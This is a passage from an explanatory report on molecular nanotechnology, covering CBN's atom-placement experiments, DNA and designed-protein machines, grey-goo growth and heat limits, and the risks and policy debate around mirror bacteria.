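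But the calculation holds only if the factory is fast, accurate and durable at once. The 2006 committee said that nobody could reliably predict the first two, and no working nanofactory exists whose lifetime could be measured. A factory a thousand times slower than Drexler's example would take six weeks to make its own mass. If it still lasted only a thousand hours, it would wear out just as it finished its first replacement and would never produce anything else. If it lasted for years, it might still transform manufacturing, but governments would have months or years to respond as the factories multiplied, rather than the days implied by the original figures.

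## What laboratories have built: placed atoms, designed proteins and folded DNA

Two lines of laboratory research bear on whether anyone could build a nanofactory. One uses a special microscope to make and break single chemical bonds on a hard surface in a vacuum, the kind of chemistry Smalley doubted. The other works in water with DNA and proteins, where Drexler expected development to start. Both have advanced a lot since the National Research Council's review in 2006, but neither has produced anything that works like a factory.

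### Moving atoms with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal probe less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a small voltage between them. In classical physics the electrons would lack the energy to cross the gap, but quantum mechanics lets a few of them through, an effect called tunnelling. The current I depends steeply on the width of the gap, d:

I ∝ e^(−2κd)

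The constant κ depends on how tightly the materials hold their electrons, and for a typical metal it is about 10 per nanometre. Widening the gap by a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom, therefore cuts the current by a factor of seven or eight. Nearly all the current flows through the probe's lowest atom. As the probe sweeps across the surface, a feedback circuit moves it up and down to hold the current steady, and the record of its height forms an image that can show single atoms.

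The probe can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had dragged xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. Xenon binds only weakly to nickel, so the probe had no strong bonds to make or break. Most later work has also moved atoms sideways. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026), a paper on this family of microscopes, notes that building things by carrying atoms vertically between probe and surface is much less common. In one example it cites, researchers repeatedly swapped silicon and tin atoms between probe and surface to write a pattern of one element in the other.

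A nanofactory needs vertical transfer, because its tools must bring in material from outside the workpiece. The main obstacle has been the probe, which researchers usually sharpen from metal wire. They rarely know the arrangement of its last few atoms, which can change whenever the probe touches something. Because the probe's tip is one of the two reagents, they can't expect to get the same reaction twice.

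### Turning the microscope around

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, dealt with this problem by swapping the roles of probe and surface. It has described the work in three preprints (papers posted online before peer review). *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) sets out the method. The moving part is a small silicon chip topped by a pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. The researchers heat the pyramid to 1,200 °C in a vacuum, which removes contaminants and lets silicon atoms settle into flat layers. The pyramid then ends in a clean plateau tens of nanometres across, where the atoms lie in regular rows. Earlier attempts to form a crystalline silicon tip inside the microscope had taken from a few hours to a month.

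Because the plateau is far too blunt to serve as an ordinary probe, the researchers image it using tall, narrow molecules scattered thinly over a second, flat piece of silicon. Each molecule has a rigid cage, built like a tiny piece of diamond but with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs anchor the cage to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms, capped by an iodine atom, sticks up from the germanium. When the plateau passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule's tip and the microscope records an image of the plateau. Moving to a neighbouring molecule gives an independent image of the same spot.

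The molecule can also react with the plateau. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts knocks off the iodine and leaves the end carbon highly reactive, with an unpaired electron. The researchers line this carbon up with a chosen atom on the plateau, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together. They know what both reagents are and can control the reagents' relative position to less than a tenth of a nanometre.

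Barrera and colleagues report using the molecule to remove single hydrogen atoms from the plateau. They first coated the plateau with hydrogen, which ties up the spare bonds of the silicon beneath. They moved the molecule 0.2 nanometres closer to a chosen hydrogen atom, drew back and took an image, then repeated the approach 0.05 nanometres further each time until the image changed. In the example they illustrate, the hydrogen came away at 0.35 nanometres. The method removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, all in an ultra-high vacuum at 4.4 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero.

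Researchers have stripped hydrogen from silicon since the 1990s using energetic electrons from the probe, but CBN does it mechanically. The team calculates that a hydrogen atom at the starting distance must cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to jump to the carbon. (Breaking a strong chemical bond takes about five electronvolts.) Typical thermal energy at 4.4 kelvin is about 3,000 times smaller than the barrier, so heat can't push the atom over it. Moving the surfaces together shrinks the barrier until it disappears. This is mechanosynthesis in the strict sense, because neither heat nor voltage is available to drive the reaction.

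### Placing carbon

Building requires adding atoms as well as removing them. In a May 2026 preprint, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same molecule to add material. They first stripped two hydrogen atoms from neighbouring rows of silicon with voltage pulses, which left two reactive sites facing each other across a trough. They then removed the iodine from a molecule, centred its carbon pair under the two sites and moved the surfaces together at zero voltage, again in steps of 0.05 nanometres.

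In the team's simulations, the end carbon next bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the molecule stretches until the bond between carbon and germanium snaps, leaving the carbon pair hanging from the plateau. The pair's free end then tips across the trough and bonds to the second site. To inspect the result, the researchers move the plateau over a fresh molecule, which can also deliver the next pair.

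They repeated the process to make an X-shaped pattern of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also placed carbon on carbon, lengthening a pair into a chain of four. To measure reliability, they counted the results of each of the four steps that build two such chains side by side, eight carbon atoms in all.

| Step | Successful attempts | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
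| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of these, the molecule pulled a hydrogen atom off the plateau instead of leaving its carbon behind. In the last step the team also found the same unwanted structure more than once, perhaps because the new carbon had bonded to the neighbouring chain. Crowding may therefore become a bigger problem as structures grow more complicated.

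These results answer Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for one reaction, since the tool holds its carbon firmly and then releases it at the right place more than nine times in ten. Differences in bond strength alone don't explain the release. The team calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond, so the carbon should, if anything, stay with the tool. A fuller simulation that includes the stretching of the whole junction does reproduce the transfer. Designers of new tools will therefore need more than a list of bond strengths, and probably a good deal of experiment too.

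### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

The hydrogen coating matters a great deal. In a June 2026 preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon pair on the plateau in 107 of 197 trials, about 54 per cent. In many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. When the carbon transferred, it could settle in any of three positions. With so little control, the team could rarely aim for an arrangement needing more than about five steps. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool.

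Blue and colleagues redesigned the molecule to do only one job. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind. The researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms. Once, the tool dislodged a second silicon atom by mistake and left it on the surface. The researchers went back and picked it up, which is the first sign of error correction in this work.

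The success at 77 kelvin is encouraging because liquid nitrogen is cheap and thermal vibration is larger there than at lower temperatures. But 77 kelvin is still far below room temperature. For a tool of given stiffness, the typical thermal displacement is about half what it would be at room temperature, and the cold also slows the unwanted rearrangements that Jones worried about. Drexler's design relies on stiffness, instead of cooling like CBN's, to limit both problems at room temperature.

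### What a 93 per cent yield can build

If the four steps in the table succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all of them without a mistake is 0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844, or about 70 per cent. The success rate for the last step comes from only 32 trials, so the true figure could plausibly be closer to 60 or 80 per cent.

The chance of completing a sequence without error falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, the chance of n perfect steps in a row is 0.93ⁿ, which is 48 per cent for ten steps and about 0.07 per cent for a hundred.

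The researchers take an image after each attempt, so they learn of mistakes immediately. If they could repair nine out of ten, the effective yield would rise to 99.3 per cent, and a hundred steps in a row would all come out right about half the time. So far they have shown how to pick up a stray silicon atom, which is easier than undoing a carbon chain that has bonded to its neighbour.

Even with repairs, error rates are far too high for a nanofactory. CBN's first carbon step fails about once in 15 attempts, nearly seven million times too often for even the simplest device in *Nanosystems*, which has 20 million atoms. A desktop factory would need an error rate as low as one in 10¹⁵.

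Silicon removal looks better, with no failures in 163 trials, but that is too few trials to detect a low error rate. A tool that failed 1 per cent of the time would complete 163 trials without a failure about one time in five. To show by counting alone that errors are as rare as one in 10¹⁵, a laboratory would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials without a failure. At a million operations a second, those trials would take 95 years.

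Placement speed is just as far from what Drexler proposed. Cowie and colleagues don't say how long a placement takes, but each one involves several images, and an STM image often takes minutes. At ten minutes for each pair of carbon atoms, one microscope would need 190 years to place 20 million atoms and 1.7 million years to build a diamond block one micrometre wide, which Drexler's proposed arm would finish in two days.

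Automation could shorten those times. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such software could run a microscope day and night and react to an image faster than a person can. But it wouldn't by itself bring one probe close to a million operations a second.

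Running many probes at once would help more, but the inverted arrangement makes that difficult. CBN has made arrays of smaller silicon pyramids, about 4 micrometres apart, to study how heating changes their shape. If an array tilted by one degree relative to the surface below, neighbouring peaks would differ in height by 70 nanometres. The molecules rise only about a third of a nanometre above the surface, so no single movement could bring both peaks to the right distance. Each peak would need its own fine control, and the microscope would start to resemble the array of tiny arms in the nanofactory design.

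Each tool molecule can also be used only once. After it gives up its carbon pair, the researchers move on to another. This works in an experiment because the surface holds plenty of spares, but a factory would have to reload its tools in place, and CBN has not yet shown that it can do this.

### Who has checked the results

Everyone who worked on the three preprints has a connection with CBN. Blue and colleagues state that all of them are or were affiliated with the company, that it has filed patents on the work, and that it is keeping the underlying data as intellectual property. Outside researchers can ask to see more. Freitas and Merkle, who have promoted this technology for decades, co-authored all three papers. The Canadian government funded the work, and CBN's parent, the Canadian Bank Note Company, helped fund at least two of the papers.

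None of the three papers seems to have appeared in a journal by early October 2026, and no other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiments. The December preprint had been submitted for peer review, according to *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), the abstract of a talk for a physics conference in June. Blue and colleagues asked Microsoft Copilot to imitate peer reviewers' comments, which may have improved the writing but does not replace review by a sceptical expert with access to the data.

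An outside expert would probably first question the identity of the products. An STM records where current flows but not which elements are present, so the team identifies each structure by comparing its image with a simulated one. The match isn't always exact. The simulated image of the four-carbon chain contains a dark line that the real image lacks, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

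One independent line of evidence supports the carbon pairs, although it also comes from CBN. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, used an ordinary metal probe to fire electrons at acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon. The electrons knocked off the hydrogen and left features that looked like the pairs from the mechanical experiments. Further pulses switched the features among three shapes but never turned them back into acetylene, as one would expect of a bare carbon pair that can sit in three positions. Because this method uses no germanium tool, the two kinds of experiment are unlikely to share the same error.

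To their credit, the preprints also report exact counts of failures and describe how to make the chips and molecules in enough detail for a well-equipped laboratory to try. But the yields leave out one kind of failure, because the researchers start only with molecules that stand upright and give a clear image. The basic findings are likely to be right, but the exact percentages deserve less trust until someone else reproduces them.

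Damian Allis, a principal scientist at CBN and a co-author of the papers, goes much further. His biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog, says that the 2026 work resolved a feasibility debate more than three decades old. That is true only of a narrow version of the debate. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in a cryonics newsletter friendly to the field, says more accurately that for these few reactions the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems turned out to be matters of design. It also lists what is missing, including reloadable tools, a wider range of reactions, parallel operation and independent replication.

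CBN's experiments also rely on a full-sized laboratory instrument to do the positioning. Nobody has tested the bearings, motors and arms of a nanofactory, about which Jones raised most of his doubts. The carbon in the experiments sits on silicon in pairs and short chains rather than in a solid block of diamond. CBN has tested only the last step in the factory, where a tool meets the workpiece, and that step works better than the critics of 2003 would have predicted.

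### Folded DNA and molecular motors

Chemists who build with DNA don't control single bonds, but they can make enormous numbers of structures. A strand of DNA carries a sequence written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A sticks to T and C sticks to G, so two strands with matching sequences bind to each other in water. Chemists can therefore control which pieces join by choosing their sequences.

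In 2006 Paul Rothemund, of the California Institute of Technology, folded DNA into flat shapes, including a smiling face. He took a strand about 7,000 letters long from a virus and added more than 200 short "staple" strands. Each staple matches separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together. He mixed everything in salty water, heated it and let it cool, and billions of copies folded at the same time, each about 100 nanometres across. Researchers have since extended the technique, called DNA origami, to three-dimensional objects and larger assemblies.

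Because every staple has its own sequence, a designer can attach another molecule to any staple and know roughly where it will end up. In Rothemund's shapes these positions were about 6 nanometres apart. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 40 times closer together, so origami can arrange components but can't direct a reaction to one atom rather than the next. Assembly is also imperfect. In 2018 a group in Munich counted the staples in one design and found that between 48 and 95 per cent were in place and usable, depending on their position, with the worst results at the edges. A missing staple matters less than a misplaced atom would in a diamond gear, because DNA structures are soft and have many staples sharing the load.

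Researchers have also built moving machines from DNA. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a small assembly line in which a DNA "walker" passed three loading stations. Each station could be set to transfer a gold particle to the walker or keep it, which allowed eight different products. In 2018 researchers in Munich attached a DNA arm to an origami plate and used electric fields to swing it to chosen positions in milliseconds, far faster than earlier DNA machines, which relied on new strands drifting into place.

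Motors have also improved. In 2025 Takanori Harashima and colleagues in Japan reported a DNA-coated particle that travels along a surface at 30 nanometres a second for about 3 micrometres, close to the performance of motor proteins in living cells. It moves because an enzyme destroys the track behind it, so it can't go back. The particle carries no tool, and the researchers don't steer it.

In 2013, David Leigh's group in Britain built the nearest thing to a synthetic ribosome. A ring-shaped molecule moved along a molecular thread, picked up three amino acids in order and joined them into a chain. About 10¹⁸ of these machines worked at once and made a few milligrams of product. The order of the amino acids was built into each thread, so a different product required a new thread. Each bond took hours to form, while a bacterial ribosome can add more than ten amino acids a second.

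These machines show that soft molecules can be programmed, carry cargo and join parts in sequence. No one has combined all three abilities in a device that builds something stiffer than itself, as Drexler's route requires.

### Proteins designed with AI

Proteins offer finer control than DNA, because their twenty kinds of amino acid can form pockets that hold a molecule in place to within a fraction of a nanometre. No one could reliably design a protein when Drexler proposed them as a starting point in 1981, but researchers now can. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. Other systems start with a task, such as gripping a particular molecule, and design a protein to perform it. A diffusion model refines a random cloud of points, step by step, into a plausible protein backbone. Another program generates a sequence of amino acids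 for that backbone, and a structure predictor checks whether the sequence should fold as intended. Researchers then order the matching gene, put it into bacteria and test the protein the bacteria make.

The method first succeeded with proteins that bind to a target. Enzymes are harder to design because they have to hold the reacting molecules in the right positions throughout a reaction. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designed enzymes that break ester bonds in several steps. Their measured structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre. In the same year a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed an enzyme for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform, and the best version carried out about 30 reactions a second. Earlier computer designs had usually needed rounds of laboratory evolution to reach such speeds.

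In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that protein design held up his plan for 40 years and that AlphaFold and diffusion models have removed the obstacle. He is largely right about this obstacle. In 1986 he told critics that engineers need only choose protein chains that fold predictably. That has turned out to be correct, although it took far more data and computing than he could have known.

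But "unblocked" describes only the first part of the path. Drexler himself says that a long chain of developments is still needed, including protein systems engineering and then several further generations of materials and devices. Each of these involves a good deal of work that nobody has done.

The earliest missing piece is the wet 3D printer that Drexler described in 2015. It would need many proteins in fixed positions, with moving parts that respond to signals, so that an operator could choose which site on a workpiece opens next. Protein designers have made some of the components. In 2022, Baker's group designed protein axles that sit inside protein rings, and the rings can occupy several positions around the axle. Nothing drives this movement, so it is random. Turning such parts into a controlled mechanism is a different problem from folding one protein correctly, and current design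 programs have much less training data for it because they train mainly on still structures.

The printer must then make something harder than protein. Its building blocks would have to dissolve in water, float without reacting, and lock into a stiff solid once they reach an open site. Living things make shell and bone by controlling where crystals grow. This is evidence that proteins can guide the growth of hard material, but no organism controls the position of every block. The printer's coarse products would then have to be good enough to build a more accurate machine.

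The next step is the change from wet to dry machines, which Jones called completely unclear. The carbon tip in CBN's experiments would take hydrogen even from water, so the soft machines that built the sealed workspace could not operate inside it. The dry machine would also need its own small arms, a full set of tools and a way to reload them. Only then would builders face the problem in *Nanosystems*, which is how to run vast numbers of arms together and combine what they make.

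CBN's approach uses a large microscope to do the first hard, dry chemistry, so it skips the wet stages. This partly answers Jones's question about the first hard machine by replacing an unknown route with a known but extremely slow one. At present speeds, a lone microscope would need 190 years to build its first simple device. The two approaches might complement each other, for instance if designed proteins made better tools or arranged them on a surface, but no published result yet combines them.

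Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck in all these later stages and AI to determine how fast they proceed. He adds that molecular dynamics programs, which calculate how atoms push and pull on each other over time, can easily model the machinery. That is reasonable for a gear whose bonds stay intact, but standard programs can't predict which bond will break when a tool pulls away. CBN needed quantum calculations and hundreds of trials to find out how a single tool behaves. AI may well shorten the search for good tools, but the experiments would still take time unless machines ran those too.

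Drexler also concedes in his article that robotics, larger production capacity and automated research, all driven by AI, point in broadly the same direction as advanced nanotechnology and have similar implications. He considers AI pivotal and the physical technologies secondary, and he asks readers to treat the article as a heads-up rather than a key argument. The best-known advocate of nanofactories thus believes that they can be developed, but that the world may be transformed before they are.

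## Runaway replicators: grey goo and its biological counterpart

The most common fear about MNT is of a machine, far beyond anything in today's laboratories, that operates in the natural environment and builds copies of itself from whatever it finds there. Freitas and Merkle trace this fear to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century. Drexler gave it its lasting form in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, that crowd out real vegetation and that no animal can eat. He also imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything, spread like pollen on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

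This became known as the grey goo problem, though the replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler argued that a machine could outcompete every living thing and still be less valuable than a weed. He concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

### Doubling on paper and in the world

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to calculate how fast runaway replicators could eat an ecosystem, a process Freitas calls "ecophagy". His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms, enough for two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At a million operations a second, it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

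Freitas puts the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. If a single replicator of mass M₀ starts the process, the mass after n doublings is

M = M₀ × 2ⁿ

The replicators would need about 109 doublings to reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. The first 59 doublings produce one kilogram of machines, and the other 50 use up the biosphere. The total time depends little on the amount of biomass, since halving it removes only one doubling.

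Bacteria show why exponential growth does not continue indefinitely. If a bacterium with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would match the mass of all living things in 34 hours. This has not happened in the more than three billion years that bacteria have existed, because they run out of food and other organisms kill them.

A diamondoid replicator would also be limited, first by energy. Rock supplies almost none. The richest source is living matter, which holds about 10⁸ joules on an average square metre of land, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in eight hours. But diamond stores more chemical energy than the wood or leaves that would supply its carbon, so the replicators would probably have to burn some of this material and could not turn all of it into copies.

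Shortages of some elements would slow replicators further. Freitas compared published designs for diamondoid machine parts with the composition of living things and found sulphur in shortest supply. The most demanding design has 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as the human body. A replicator limited by its sulphur supply might therefore take over an hour to copy itself, and the three hours would become five days. A better design might need less sulphur, so this limit is less firm than the others.

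The replicators would also need time to spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. Ten thousand evenly spaced starting points would cut this to six hours, but somebody would have to put replicators at each one. Replicators that escaped from one laboratory by accident would therefore spread much more slowly than those released at many sites in a planned attack.

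### Speed against heat

Freitas thought waste heat would be the tightest limit. The Earth absorbs sunlight and sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If the replicators release heat E over a time t, the temperature T settles where

P + E/t = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is the sunlight absorbed, R is the Earth's radius, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The planet gets hotter as the time t gets shorter. Half the growth happens in the final doubling, so Freitas asked how long that doubling must take to keep the Earth below a chosen temperature. He assumed building a kilogram of replicator would release 100 megajoules. He also gave figures for more efficient machines, down to the 0.1 megajoules per kilogram that Drexler considered possible in theory.

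| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 10 megajoules | At 0.1 megajoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | about 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Without replicators, the Earth in this simple model has an average temperature of 8 °C. The oceans could in principle absorb all the heat and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the replicators would be on leaves and soil under an insulating layer of still air, so most of the heat would stay close to them.

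The paper's best-known figure, the 20 months in the first row, is for replicators that warm the planet by only 4 °C, which Freitas took to be roughly the least warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. By his own formula, the earlier doublings that heat also slows would take about another 20 months. In a second case, the replicators double every 100 seconds until they amount to a hundred-thousandth of all living matter. They then slow down to keep the planet at 27 °C, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas concluded that their heat would reveal fast replicators and that slow ones would leave time for a defence.

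In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post written soon after the paper appeared, Finney (2000) praised the calculations but rejected the conclusion. The 20-month case assumes that replicators stay cool to avoid notice while they eat the biosphere, but people would notice the missing forests long before they detected any warming. The times also depend heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If replicators used 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

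Freitas's heat figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. The times in the 100-megajoule column imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but he calculates elsewhere that burning all the living matter on Earth would release only about 10²³. If the replicators get their energy by eating the biosphere, those times are at least five times too long, and the seven months becomes six or seven weeks. The trade-off between speed and heat is real, but Freitas doesn't show that it would leave months to respond.

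### Defence

Freitas proposed an immediate moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators, satellite monitoring of the ground for unexplained hot spots, and regular sampling of soil, sea and air. He also called for research into non-replicating defensive nanorobots that governments could build in advance. He argued that defenders would have three advantages: they can prepare, they spend no effort on reproducing, and breaking a machine is easier than building one. He conceded that once attackers stop copying themselves and begin to destroy, only preparation remains a full advantage.

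Freitas's "grey dust" variant might leave little time to respond. The replicators float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. They would multiply for almost two days before they dimmed the sun by 1 per cent, which instruments could detect. Three and a half hours later they would block it, and their growth would stop being exponential because they would be shading one another. Freitas proposes launching 88 kilograms of robots carrying fine nets from each of a million sites, which could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. More sensitive dust monitors might detect the replicators earlier, but someone would still have to build the fleet in advance.

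Finney objected that Freitas treats detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. The most ambitious version of Freitas's plan has 10²¹ robots inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. That would require some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in the paper are less efficient than grass. The defence could work only if the defenders were well ahead of whoever built the replicators, and Freitas gives little reason to expect that. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already warned in Wired that a protective shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

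### The 2004 revision

Drexler later tried to separate MNT from grey goo. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, his 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix in the Institute of Physics journal Nanotechnology, argued for factories over self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a British education weekly, Drexler (2004) called the factory approach simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from research plans and competition between states. The complaint was fair, although his own book had started much of that talk.

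A free-living replicator has to find raw material, break it down, extract energy, protect itself, carry a full set of instructions and build all of its own parts. A nanofactory divides the work among machines fixed in place and depends on outside supplies. Chemical plants purify its feedstock, a cable brings its power and an outside computer sends its instructions. An arm that broke loose would lose all three and stop working. A factory could still make the parts of another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but each new factory would need an owner willing to supply it.

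The design also makes replicators unlikely to evolve from factory parts. Bacteria adapt because they can survive many small changes to their genes, and a few of those changes help. A factory arm has no genes to pass on, and a random change to a precisely fitted machine usually breaks it. Freitas had similarly judged in 2000 that replicators able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident alone. The laboratory accident in Drexler's 1986 warning is therefore unlikely, provided that manufacturers build factories of this kind and nobody experiments with free-living machines.

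Someone could still set out to build a replicator deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow one, and they wanted governments to ban building it. They thought it would be difficult to build and that few people would have reason to try. A ban and a lack of motive would restrain most people, but the skills needed to make nanofactories would presumably help anyone who tried anyway. Open Philanthropy reached a similar position in 2015, concluding that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately and that it was highly uncertain whether anybody could.

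### Would a replicator have to be a cell?

Some sceptics argue that even if a sealed factory works, similar machinery would fail for chemical reasons when it had to feed itself in soil or seawater.

A machine that depends on a scarce element can multiply only as fast as it collects that element, so the design favours carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which make up most of a cell. The interior is harder to design. If it were dry, loose parts would stick together, and if it held a vacuum, its openings would leak, as critics feared they would in the factory. Filling the machine with water would solve both problems but spoil the reactive carbon tools.

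Digestion is harder still, because soil and leaves contain thousands of kinds of molecule. To take them apart at ordinary temperatures, a machine needs catalysts that bind one kind, change shape and let go, as enzymes do. Enzymes need water, and a machine that makes enzymes needs something like a ribosome. Such a replicator would essentially be a cell, and it is hard to see what robotic arms would add to it.

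Defenders of Drexler's designs have good answers to some of this. Strong chemical bonds can hold parts in place so they never drift and clump. *Nanosystems* describes pumps for keeping a small chamber empty, which in principle takes little energy. Emptying a litre of space against the pressure of the atmosphere takes about 100 joules, while Freitas allows 100 million joules for building a kilogram of replicator. A catalyst could also be made from a framework with stronger bonds than a protein's, which could bend as an enzyme does and still survive temperatures that would disable an enzyme. A device with a diamond shell could reproduce without cutting the shell open, by building folded panels inside itself and pushing them out.

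These answers show that the sceptics have not proved a replicator impossible. But most of them concern the machine's internal workings, and don't explain how it would get raw material from its surroundings. The desktop factory takes in a clean solution of a few small molecules, and nobody has designed an equivalent that can start with a leaf. Freitas suspected that the nearest danger was a replicator that consumed one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. He estimated that the asphalt in all the world's roads has 0.6 per cent of the mass of living matter, so a replicator limited to asphalt would ruin the roads and then run out of material.

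Even if the sceptics are completely right and a successful replicator has to resemble a cell, that is less reassuring than it sounds, because biologists would be best placed to make one.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Its internal chemistry would work just as well, but other organisms recognize molecules largely by shape and might fail to recognize it. No such organism exists, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all of a cell's molecules would have to be reversed together.

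In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to make them, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) first explain how such bacteria might evade the immune system. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, partly by cutting up foreign proteins and displaying the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and often fail to provoke antibodies, so mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in people, other animals and perhaps plants.

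Similarly, in the wider environment, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some common nutrients have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

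This danger does not depend on fast copying. A population grows whenever births exceed deaths, and wild bacteria stay in check largely because so many die. If births among mirror bacteria exceeded deaths by just 1 per cent a day, their numbers would double every ten weeks and grow a billionfold in about six years. Freitas's satellites would detect no heat from this growth. Adamala and colleagues also doubt that defenders could catch up, because nobody could spread antibiotics or resistant crops through the whole biosphere.

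The main scientific uncertainty is how a mirror cell would behave outside a laboratory, which nobody can test directly without making one. A Russian-language news report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, says that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The US National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list the detection of mirror cells among the technical questions participants raised.

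Estimates of timing differ too. Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability was probably at least a decade away. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in a 2025 article for Think Global Health. Vaughn Cooper, a co-author of the technical report behind the warning, said in a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* that scientists could develop it within a decade if they had enough money and people.

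After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Two writers in Think Global Health knew of no project that still aimed to create mirror life. They want work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

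Governments have moved more slowly. They had set out no policy by the end of July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Another RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), advises the United States to start immediately on laws and treaties, which take years, and to expect only limited help from countermeasures. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of that report, this is urgent because there may be few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

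There has been less independent checking than the number of official-looking documents suggests. Kalra and colleagues treat the scientists' assessment as sufficient reason to plan and don't try to test it. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that works with the original authors. The case for caution is still strong, because mirror bacteria would offer little that mirror molecules made by other means could not, and even a modest chance of irreversible harm outweighs such a small benefit.

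### Replicators without nanotechnology

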